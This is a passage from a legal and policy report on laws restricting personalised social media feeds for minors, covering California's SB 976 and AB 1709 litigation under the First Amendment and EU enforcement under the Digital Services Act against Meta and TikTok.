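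The bill was originally closer to a ban on accounts. The California State Assembly's *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis of the April version, describes a ban on accounts that use addictive feeds for under-16s, and lists notifications and endless scrolling as possible addictive features. The final version lets children keep an account without the restricted features. In its findings, the legislature still defends "a minimum age requirement for social media use", which fits the earlier draft better. This mismatch could be a problem if a court asks how closely the ban matches the legislature's reasons for it.

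Prosecutors may also have trouble with the phrase that introduces the statute's list, "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use". If those words only describe the list, the state only has to prove that a child under 16 received a personalised feed. If they add a condition, the state also has to prove what the company intended and what it could have foreseen. Companies might dispute the intent. YouTube, for example, says that it optimises for long-term satisfaction.

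The maximum civil penalty under AB 1709 is $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one. A platform that gave personalised feeds to 10,000 children under 16 would risk up to $250 million in penalties if it acted negligently and up to $500 million if it acted knowingly. The court must consider the platform's size, the severity and length of the violation, and any good-faith effort to comply. Only the attorney general or a local public prosecutor can bring a case, so families cannot use the law to claim damages.

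AB 1709 sets no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day SB 976's age requirement begins. Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, points out that AB 1709 has no age-checking system of its own. It relies on the Digital Age Assurance Act, which also starts that day and under which operating systems and app stores send apps the user's age bracket. If the age bracket is not available, the platform uses the method that SB 976 requires.

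### What the Supreme Court left open

The companies' case rests mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or play down users' posts. According to *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026), by Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the Court concluded that the First Amendment protects the moderation choices behind Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as editorial choices, and that a company can express itself by presenting a selection of other people's speech.

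The Court was extending older cases in which a state had interfered with a speaker's choice of what to include. In 1974 it struck down a Florida statute that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In 1995 it held that Massachusetts could not force parade organisers to include a group whose message they did not want to convey.

In a footnote in *Moody*, the Court declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked in a separate opinion what should happen if an algorithm automatically shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, such as posts similar to those the user engaged with before. Much of the later disagreement has been over the word "solely", because the large platforms rank by behaviour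 and also apply content standards.

*Moody* also made it harder to have an entire law struck down. A company can bring an as-applied challenge to protect itself from a law, or a facial challenge to block the law for everyone. To win a facial challenge on free speech grounds, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That requires evidence about every kind of service the law covers.

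### The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 2025

NetChoice challenged SB 976 before most of it could take effect. On 31 December 2024, Judge Edward Davila blocked the rules on notifications and annual reports but let the limits on feeds stand, as EPIC's *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go Into Effect* (2024) reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended the whole Act while it heard NetChoice's appeal.

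The court ruled largely for California on 9 September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for a three-judge panel that NetChoice had not produced the evidence needed for a facial challenge. He asked how the Act applied to ESPN.com, chess.com, Airbnb and thousands of other sites. Without knowing that, the court could not compare the Act's valid applications with its invalid ones. He conceded that the Supreme Court's test may make it unrealistic to produce such evidence.

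NetChoice could not bring the as-applied challenge either, because whether the First Amendment protects a feed depends on how that company's algorithm works. In Nelson's view, algorithms fall on a spectrum. The First Amendment probably protects one that carries out the directions of human editors or promotes the platform's own message, while one at the other end, which gives users what their behaviour suggests they want, is probably not expressive. The court could not place each feed on that spectrum without the companies themselves in the case.

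The panel did rule fully on two of the default settings. Nelson found that the ban on showing like counts targeted a particular message, since a platform could show a post but not say how many people had liked it. The ban therefore had to meet the strictest test, and it failed because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The private-account default did not target a message, so it faced a more lenient test and passed. The panel refused to rule on age checks because the attorney general had not yet written the regulations.

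The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) welcomed the decision and noted that most of SB 976 could now take effect. NetChoice asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) argued that the panel had read *Moody* too narrowly and had given lower courts no workable test for telling which feeds are expressive. Meanwhile, the companies sued in their own names, as the panel had said was necessary. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed on 13 November, cites the ruling as the reason for suing.

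### The feed as a mirror

The three companies asked Davila for a preliminary injunction, which would stop California from enforcing the feed provisions against them until the case ends. To get one, they had to show that they were likely to win. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, ruled on 5 August that they had not shown this.

1. The First Amendment protects expression. A company that arranges other people's speech has a claim only if the arrangement itself expresses something, which a list in order of time does not.
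2. Each company says that its feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting".
3. The companies choose the sentence, but they do not decide what "this" is. A model fills that blank from the user's watch history and other data, without any understanding of the videos.
4. The feed is therefore "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".
5. Moderation is different. People write rules against nudity or hate speech, the rules apply whoever the user is, and they carry a "moral valence", meaning a judgment that some material is bad.
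6. SB 976 leaves those rules alone and does not force a platform to carry anything. It restricts only the use of information about a minor to choose what the minor sees, so it does not limit the company's speech.

He illustrated the third step with cat videos. A platform shows someone a series of them because that person watched similar videos to the end and the model predicts that more will do well. The platform has not decided that cats are good, and its directors may have no opinion about cats.

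The companies replied that people are involved throughout, because engineers build the system, monitor it and decide what it should maximise. Davila rejected this argument because he thought that choosing to maximise engagement expresses nothing by itself, and that human involvement cannot turn something without a message into speech. He added that a recommender may promote material that the company's own standards condemn, such as posts encouraging self-harm.

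Davila called his ruling preliminary and said that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional. He wrote that Bonta could enforce them for the time being.

### The appeal and the suits against AB 1709

The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a case now known as *Meta v. Bonta*. They also asked Davila to suspend the feed provisions during the appeal. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that he refused in late August because they had not shown that compliance would cause them irreparable harm. They then made the same request to the Ninth Circuit, where Meta said that without prompt relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). California filed its arguments on 6 October, when the appeal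 was still undecided.

In early November the three companies sued separately over AB 1709. *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) describes the suits as an attempt to stop the law before it takes effect in January. The companies argue that the law overrides their editorial discretion and parents' choices, according to *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (The Dispute Index, 2026). Federal courts were still considering the suits in mid-November, when Calvert (2026) urged them in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* to block the law, which he called deeply flawed.

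The companies' argument about parents is new, and it partly reverses an earlier one. NetChoice had objected to SB 976 because it makes a teenager's access to lawful speech depend on a parent's permission. The companies now object that AB 1709 does not let parents give permission. The two objections are consistent, since a state could interfere too much in either way. But the change removes one of California's defences. Nelson had pointed out that families who did not share the state's worries could opt out of SB 976, and parents of younger children will not be able to opt out of AB 1709.

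According to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*, the new suits also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. Relying on it is in tension with the claim that a feed is the company's own speech. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the usual assumption that as a platform adds more of its own, its protection under Section 230 weakens and its protection under the First Amendment strengthens. Davila's order casts doubt on that trade-off, because a court could find that personalisation goes beyond passing on other people's material but is still not speech, which would leave the companies with neither protection. The companies can answer that Section 230 protects a publisher's decisions about other people's material,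 including how to select and order posts.

### Whether ranking is an editorial choice

A ranking system's results depend on the company's choices as well as the user's behaviour, so a mirror is a poor comparison. The same record of the cooking enthusiast's behaviour could put either recipes or crash clips first, depending on whether the company counted watch time. Meta's system scores posts in much the same way as X's, and the weights someone at the company chooses determine which of a user's interests the feed reflects.

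This weakens the fourth step of Davila's argument, but it does not show that the choices express anything. A shop's opening hours affect its customers' lives, but nobody would call them a message. EPIC and a group of law scholars told the court that the companies' choices are designed to evaluate users and take no account of what the selected posts mean. EPIC (2026) adds that features for maximising engagement operate regardless of content and that the companies added them because they were profitable. A company that gave replies a high weight because it valued public debate, and said so, would have a better claim to be expressing something than one that did it to sell advertising. The companies could bring evidence of that kind as the case continues.

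Calvert attacks the idea of a moral valence, asking why the Constitution should protect a decision that some content is bad but not a decision that some content will interest a particular person. The objection has force, because the editor of a sports page picks matches that will interest readers without making a moral judgment, yet no court would deny that the page is speech. The Supreme Court's protection for moral judgments about art and literature, which Davila cites, does not imply that other judgments are unprotected. In the parade case, the Court also said that speakers do not need a narrow, briefly stated message to be protected.

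Most of Davila's argument holds without the moral test. The sports editor has read the articles and decided what belongs on the page, whereas a recommender predicts how a user will react, and nobody at the company has to have seen the video or formed a view of it. Human judgment about content, which Nelson also used as the measure for his spectrum, gives Davila a firmer reason to treat moderation and personalisation differently.

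This view would have some odd results, though. X would have weakened its claim to be speaking when it dropped hand-built features from its ranking. A company that wanted protection could add rules written by its staff, such as one favouring local news, and then describe the whole feed as edited. Nelson does not explain how much editing would be enough.

The companies next argue that moderation and personalisation are too closely mixed to separate. Calvert notes that, according to *Moody*, the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube reflect the judgments in the platforms' standards. If so, neither feed responds "solely" to behaviour, and the footnote does not apply to them. Meta made the same point. Davila replied that the two happen at different stages, since the platform first removes material that breaks its rules and then ranks what is left.

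That answer is too neat, because platforms also use their standards to demote posts, and demotion may happen during the ranking itself. A better way to separate the two is by the data they use. A simplified score might be

Score = q(post) + Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ | user)

where q is the company's own rating of a post, the same for everyone, and the second term is its prediction of how this user will react. SB 976 allows the platform to keep q, even if it lowers every post that glorifies dieting or raises every post from a museum. It restricts the second term, which depends on the user. A company can therefore express its opinion of a post to a minor without knowing anything about what the minor has watched.

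This separates the two parts but does not settle what *Moody* means for feeds that contain both. The companies read the decision as protecting the main feeds as they were, including their personalisation. Davila reads it as protecting the moderation within them, and says that some moderation does not make an entire feed expressive. His reading fits the facts of the case better because the Florida and Texas laws targeted moderation, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the rest of the feed was speech.

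Perhaps the companies' best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court in 2011 struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using individual doctors' prescribing records to market medicines to them. The companies say that they, too, use information about their audience to decide what to present. Davila accepted that such data can make a message more persuasive, but said that the drug companies' marketing was already speech, while a personalised feed has no message to improve. If the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are expressive, *Sorrell* becomes much harder to distinguish.

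### What minors have a right to receive

Users have First Amendment rights of their own, including a right to receive speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief in September 2026 with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. Mackey (2026) explains in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the case has largely been about the companies' rights, and that the three groups want the court to consider teenagers' rights as well. They say that SB 976 prevents young people from relying on tools that bring them other people's speech. Calvert similarly objects that California is making it harder for minors to receive lawful videos they are likely to want, even though the Supreme Court has said that minors have significant free speech rights.

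Davila first replied that this again depends on whether the companies express anything when they personalise a feed. This seems mistaken. The speech a teenager wants to receive is the video, and its maker is a speaker whether or not the platform is one too. Even if the feed were no more expressive than a telephone line, a law that made it harder to hear people on the line could still burden free speech.

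His second reply, that SB 976 removes nothing from any platform, is better. Minors can still search for whatever they like and, as Nelson noted, follow the people who make it. Davila contrasted SB 976 with a federal law on sexually explicit cable channels, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000. To comply with that law, most cable operators stopped showing the channels for two-thirds of the day, so viewers could not get the programmes at all during those hours.

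The companies say that search is not enough on a service the size of YouTube, which hosts 20 billion videos. Search works for someone who can name what she wants, but a teenager who has never heard of bookbinding will not look for it. A personalised feed might show it to her because people with similar habits enjoyed it. A feed ranked by overall popularity could introduce her to new subjects but would seldom show her rare ones. The law therefore does some harm, mostly by making it harder for users to discover things they would not search for. New York and other states told the court that California's Act lets platforms recommend anything that responds to a user's deliberate conduct. This overstates what the Act allows, because a like is not an express request under New York's law and is probably not one under California's either.

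In ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), a Meta spokesperson raises a related worry, saying that the company also uses personalisation to give teenagers material suited to their age. Davila pointed out that SB 976 appears to let a platform use signals about whether someone is a minor. Meta could therefore keep unsuitable posts away from all minors, but could not use what each minor has watched to choose among the suitable ones.

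California's main answer, which Bonta gave in his October filing, is that the feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports. The legislature had found that about 95 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 use at least one social media platform and that more than a third use one almost constantly. It also cited a report by the US Surgeon General that linked social media to poor sleep, depression and self-harm. The usage figures don't show how much of that use is due to personalised ranking. If a court asked the state to justify SB 976, the state would need evidence about the ranking in particular.

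One of the state's examples could help the law's challengers. At a hearing in June, California described a girl who lost consciousness after a "blackout challenge" video reached her feed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The danger came from what the video showed, and the First Amendment is strictest when a state restricts speech because of its content. California can reply that the example shows how little a recommender takes account of what it recommends. But the state's case for SB 976 is safer when it focuses on hours of use and lost sleep, which do not depend on what the videos show.

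### Levels of scrutiny and a law for adults

How much evidence California needs depends on which of these arguments prevails. Davila considered only whether the feeds are expressive and did not decide which level of scrutiny applies, meaning the test a court uses to decide whether a restriction is justified. The table shows what each view would imply, though the last column is an inference because no court has ruled on a law of this kind for adults.

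| View of the law | Level of scrutiny | What the state must show | Prospects of a similar law for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| It restricts no speech by the company and does not seriously burden users (Davila) | Rational basis, the test for ordinary business regulation | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | Good |
| It burdens speech, but without regard to content | Intermediate | An important interest, and a rule not substantially broader than that interest requires | Uncertain |
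| It singles out speech by its content | Strict | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | Very poor |

If the Ninth Circuit accepts the companies' argument or EFF's, the most likely result is the one in the middle row. NetChoice argued for strict scrutiny of the whole Act, partly because it exempts sites limited to commercial transactions and consumer reviews. Nelson called that a close question but held that the exemption did not depend on the content of speech. The private-account default passed intermediate scrutiny because it plausibly reduces the time minors spend on a platform and California took a fairly careful approach.

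AB 1709 would be harder to defend under that test because it allows no exception for parents who think a personalised feed is good for their child, so a court could say that SB 976 already offers a less restrictive way to protect children. But AB 1709 covers only those under 16, which would help its defence because the legislature's findings about brain development and weak self-control are more persuasive for a 12-year-old than for someone about to turn 18.

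Davila's central argument, that a feed is a mirror for its user, applies to adults as well as minors. A state that relied on it could require adults' feeds to start without personalisation, or even ban behavioural ranking, and a company would have only a weak claim that the law restricted its own speech. Users would have a stronger claim, because adults have the full right to receive lawful speech and the state cannot claim to be supporting their parents. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would need evidence that personalised ranking harms adults, and it would have to explain why a switch that each adult could use was not enough. A law that left the choice with the user would therefore be much easier to defend than a ban.

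Rules that look milder than a restriction on personalised feeds are not always safer from a free speech challenge. The courts that let California restrict such feeds blocked its ban on like counts and its requirement that platforms publish an annual report. Both rules directly regulated what a company says, the first by forbidding a statement and the second by compelling one. A notice of the kind proposed in the Filter Bubble Transparency Act would also compel a statement, although courts are often more lenient when a business has to give consumers plain facts about its product. A limit on the data a feed may use avoids this problem as long as courts agree with Davila that the feed itself conveys no message. His view does not bind the federal court in New York City that is hearing NetChoice's case against the SAFE for Kids Act, and neither will the Ninth Circuit's.

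## The EU Digital Services Act and the choice of a feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer every user a feed that does not rely on profiling. Adults and children have had this option since 2023. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Meta had made the option hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and that the apps kept switching users back to the profiled feed. The DSA also requires these platforms to reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has used this duty to challenge default feeds. In November 2026 it said TikTok should base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for rather than on how long they watch.

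### The duties in the Act

Article 27 applies to nearly all online platforms. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system, meaning the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees. If it offers more than one way of ordering the feed, users must be able to choose between them and switch at any time, using a control that is easy to reach from the feed. But Article 27 does not require a platform to offer a second option.

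Article 38 requires "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, although the profiled version can remain the default. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of what the law means for online advertising, points out that advertisements count as recommendations too, so users should also be able to turn off advertising based on profiling.

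Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess systemic risks, including harm to public health, minors and users' wellbeing, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. The assessment must consider how the design of the platforms' recommender systems contributes to these risks. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

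| Duty | Platforms covered | Effect on a user who never opens the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Nearly all | Same feed, with an explanation in the terms and conditions |
| Offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | Very large | Same feed |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large | Possibly a different feed, if milder measures do not work |

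Article 38 differs from both American texts in how it separates chosen settings from inferred behaviour. Its test is whether the software evaluates or predicts anything about the user, regardless of whether she supplied the data deliberately or for what purpose. A newest-first list of posts from the cooking accounts she follows probably involves no profiling, because the software only has to look up whom she follows. If the platform ranks the same posts by the predicted chance that she will enjoy them, it is profiling her, even if the prediction uses only her follows and her "not interested" clicks. A platform could therefore build its main feed entirely on explicit signals and still have to offer one without profiling.

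The disclosure duty has had a weak start. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) notes that the law leaves terms such as "plain and intelligible language" undefined, so platforms and their auditors set their own standards. It also cites research on the reasons TikTok gives for individual recommendations, which found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Those labels are separate from the general explanation that Article 27 requires, but they are a reason to check a platform's description of its own ranking independently.

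### Feeds without profiling and how many people use them

Before the Dutch ruling, Instagram users could reach a chronological feed through the Instagram logo at the top of the screen, and Facebook users had to go to a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. TikTok said in August 2023 that its For You feed without profiling would show videos that were popular in the user's area and around the world. Article 38 allows both chronological and popularity-based feeds, because it requires only that the option not be based on profiling.

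There seems to be no published figure for how many people use these feeds. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often users adjust their recommendations, including by switching to a feed without profiling.

The nearest available figures concern other controls on TikTok. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under an EU code on disinformation, covers the second half of 2025. About 4.2 million people in the EU filtered words or hashtags out of their For You feed, and users clicked the feed's refresh button about 3.2 million times. TikTok had 178 million monthly users in the EU in that period, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. So about 2.4 per cent used the filter, and at most 1.8 per cent used the refresh button.

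The figure for "not interested" is much higher, at 61.2 million, but the filing describes it as a number of users in one place and a number of clicks in another. It could mean that about a third of TikTok's EU audience used the button, or that there was only one click for every three users in six months. Either way, people used the button far more than the filter, perhaps because they can reach it from the video itself without looking through the settings.

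TikTok's switch for turning off personalisation is also in the settings, so its use may also be in the low single figures, but that is a guess. Low use would not show that people had failed to find the switch, since many may prefer the personalised feed. Researchers would need to compare users who have a prominent, lasting switch with users who do not to tell these explanations apart. The Dutch case allows a similar comparison, because Meta had to improve the switch only in the Netherlands.

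### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in September 2025. It used a fast procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was due to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October. According to Fabbri, the group made four complaints. Users could not easily find the feed without profiling. The apps returned to the profiled feed at the start of each session and whenever the user moved to another section. Users could not make their choice permanent. The feed without profiling also had a noticeably different interface that lacked essential functions.

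The District Court of Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom and against Meta on 2 October. It considered the freedom to choose a recommender system fundamental to how people gather information, and therefore to elections. Its main argument was that a user has to act deliberately to select the feed without profiling, and that moving from the home page to Reels, Instagram's section for short videos, is not a deliberate decision to undo that selection. Meta's app had treated it as one, which the court ruled it may not do.

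The court also thought that making people repeat the choice leads to "choice fatigue". A user who opens Instagram eight times a day and changes section twice each time would have to select the alternative 24 times a day to stay out of the profiled feed. The court found this requirement contrary to Article 25 of the DSA, which prohibits dark patterns, meaning interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or make it harder for them to choose freely.

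The court ordered Meta to make the option of a feed without profiling directly and easily accessible for each type of content, and to keep users' selection when they moved around the app or reopened it, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025). As a model, the court cited the comments section in Meta's own apps, where users can tap "For you" or "Latest". Users still have to choose the chronological feed once, and those who do nothing keep the profiled feed, although some reports described the outcome as a right to a chronological feed by default.

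Meta had two weeks to comply. It argued that any order should last only until the election, since the matter would no longer be urgent afterwards, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. If the judges had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to change anything. Fabbri concludes that the company did not intend to comply at all, but that may go too far, because companies often make alternative arguments in court.

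The Amsterdam Court of Appeal then postponed the deadline to 31 December, according to EDRi's *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit* (2025). The election that had made the case urgent therefore took place without the new controls. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, six days late. About 4 per cent of users could not see them until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

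Meta also appealed against the ruling itself. The day before the hearing, it withdrew all but its procedural objections, which mainly concerned whether the case had been urgent. On 10 March 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty for non-compliance from €5 million to €10 million. The court agreed that the automatic reset was a dark pattern, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds*. In May, Bits of Freedom said that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law but does not reconsider the facts. If Meta wins there, it may be able to give Dutch users the same version as the rest of the EU again.

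*What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025) describes the ruling as one of the first successful uses of the DSA in a civil lawsuit. Meta objects that the question belongs to the Commission and other European-level regulators, not to national courts. The DSA allows private lawsuits, but Meta has a practical point, since courts in 27 countries could each order a different interface. The objection would carry more weight if the Commission had explained how platforms should design the control that Article 27 requires, but Fabbri notes that it had not done so by July 2026.

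The audits required by the DSA had also missed the problem. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and in the first round, published in late 2024, Meta's auditors concluded that the feed option was easy to access, as Solarova and colleagues report. The auditors used methods from financial reporting, which establish whether a control exists and works at the moment of inspection, so a switch that resets itself an hour later can still pass. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run simulated users through the app and observe what the algorithm does, which would be much more likely to reveal a reset.

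### TikTok's design and the finding of February 2026

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on 6 February 2026. These findings set out its case so that the company can respond before any final decision. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. According to the Commission, constantly "rewarding" users with new content feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode".

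The Commission says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also objects that users can easily dismiss TikTok's existing screen time reminders and that its parental controls demand time and skill from parents. The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports and internal data, the company's answers to requests for information, published research, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction.

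The Commission thought TikTok needed to change the "basic design" of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. It did not explain in the announcement how TikTok should adapt the recommender system. The law firm Schjødt, in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, takes the finding to mean that platforms must redesign core features and cannot rely on optional controls.

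*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available. Its parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025. A fine of 6 per cent of that amount would be about $11 billion.

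### Meta and the call for a "youth mode"

On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Meta. It wanted Instagram and Facebook to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, provide effective screen time breaks and make their recommender system "less engagement-oriented", according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). These changes would apply to the ordinary versions of both services, including for adults.

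Four days later, members of the European Parliament, not the Commission, demanded a "youth mode". South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) reports that they wanted social media platforms in general to offer children a mode without addictive features or targeted advertising. The Parliament's culture committee also made other requests, including an EU code of conduct for influencers. The call for a youth mode does not bind any company. It is also narrower than the Commission's demand to Meta, because a youth mode would leave adults' feeds as they are.

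### The For You feed and the finding of November 2026

The Commission's next step against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, addressed the behavioural feedback loop in the For You feed. The more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and the Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

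Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and complied with TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such video may do no harm, but officials argued that hundreds or thousands of them damage mental wellbeing. The Commission did not need the exact algorithm for its tests, and it is keeping its methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge the evidence, although TikTok has the right to examine and challenge it.

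The Commission also tested the ways users can try to escape. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and "not interested" stopped working after a while. In the earlier example of the crash clips, watch time similarly outweighed explicit signals. If the Commission is right, the control TikTok's users use most often has no lasting effect. The Commission proposes that TikTok base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on implicit signals such as viewing time.

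TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). But the company acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm wellbeing even when every video complies with the rules. The disagreement is largely about whether TikTok measured this risk properly and did enough about it.

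Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds several weaknesses in that assessment. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes long hours of use and comparing oneself with others. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to avoid showing a series of videos on the same sensitive theme. TikTok does not specify in the assessment how much repetition it tolerates, and it supports the lower rating with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it removed.

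Those figures cannot show whether dispersion works. If a user watches 200 videos in an evening, 60 of them about sadness, and none breaks the rules, TikTok removes nothing. Its removal figures are the same as if she had watched only one about sadness. Isola argues that the safeguards should be judged by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repeated.

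According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, an internal review found that TikTok had used about 10 per cent of its users as a control group, who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing this group with other users could show how much the changes helped. But the group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case shows why it is hard to justify testing a safety measure by withholding it, although it does not prove that the changes would have saved him.

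By early November 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision on TikTok's addictive design or its For You feed, and there were no reports of binding commitments from the company. The Meta case was also unresolved, and a separate investigation into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

### From an off switch to the default feed

Both companies must already offer a feed without profiling, but the Commission still objected to their default feeds. This makes sense if the risk comes from compulsive use, because people who have trouble putting the app down are poorly placed to look for a setting that makes it less absorbing. The same reasoning explains why the Commission was unimpressed by reminders that users can dismiss. The option to turn off profiling is more useful to someone who has already decided she wants a different feed, and the Dutch ruling makes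 it considerably better for her.

It is less clear that Articles 34 and 35 give the Commission enough power to change the default. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the finding against Meta "contestable" and says the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. The two articles require platforms to reduce risks effectively, but they do not prohibit infinite scroll or the use of watch time. A company can argue that it should be free to choose among effective measures. The Commission answers that TikTok has tried milder measures and they have failed.

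TikTok might offer a strict limit on repetition, for example no more than one video about sadness in every twenty, and continue to use watch time for everything else, such as recipes. But someone would have to decide which themes are harmful when repeated, and software would have to recognise them reliably. A rule requiring explicit signals, such as follows, avoids those decisions. However, it would do little for a teenager who deliberately follows thirty dieting accounts, since those alone would fill her feed with dieting. If the Commission wants to insist on explicit signals, it will need evidence that they produce fewer rabbit holes than a well-enforced limit on repetition would.

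TikTok and Meta can challenge any final decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to decide how far a duty to reduce risk allows the Commission to dictate the design of a feed. The Commission already proposed a more specific rule for children in September 2026. Its KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to minors. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

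## The EU KIDS Act and the bar on implicit signals for minors

In July 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidance advising platforms to rank minors' feeds mainly by explicit signals, such as chosen topics, and to be cautious with implicit ones, such as watch time. On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would make much of this guidance law. Platforms would have to switch off recommendations based on implicit signals for users under 18 and for adults who have not confirmed their age. Platforms could still infer new interests from the accounts and topics teenagers choose, so the feed would still adapt to them, but based on much less evidence.

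### The guidelines of July 2025

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, with an exception for small companies. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls this duty very vague and says that only the guidelines made the EU's expectations clearer. The guidelines are not binding, but they will influence how the Commission judges compliance, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors*.

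In the guidelines, the European Commission defines implicit signals as data that "infer user preferences from their activities", such as viewing time and click-through rates. Explicit signals are feedback and interactions that indicate a user's explicit preferences, such as surveys, reports and the "stated and deliberative selection of topics of interest". A footnote adds buttons such as "Show me less/more" and "This is not for me". Under the guidelines, platforms should prioritise explicit signals and use implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.

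The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, calls this the first regulatory framework to distinguish between explicit and implicit signals. New York had earlier drawn the same distinction in a non-binding statement of intent. The institute argues that explicit signals give minors a chance to reflect on how they use a service, which may curb automatic habits.

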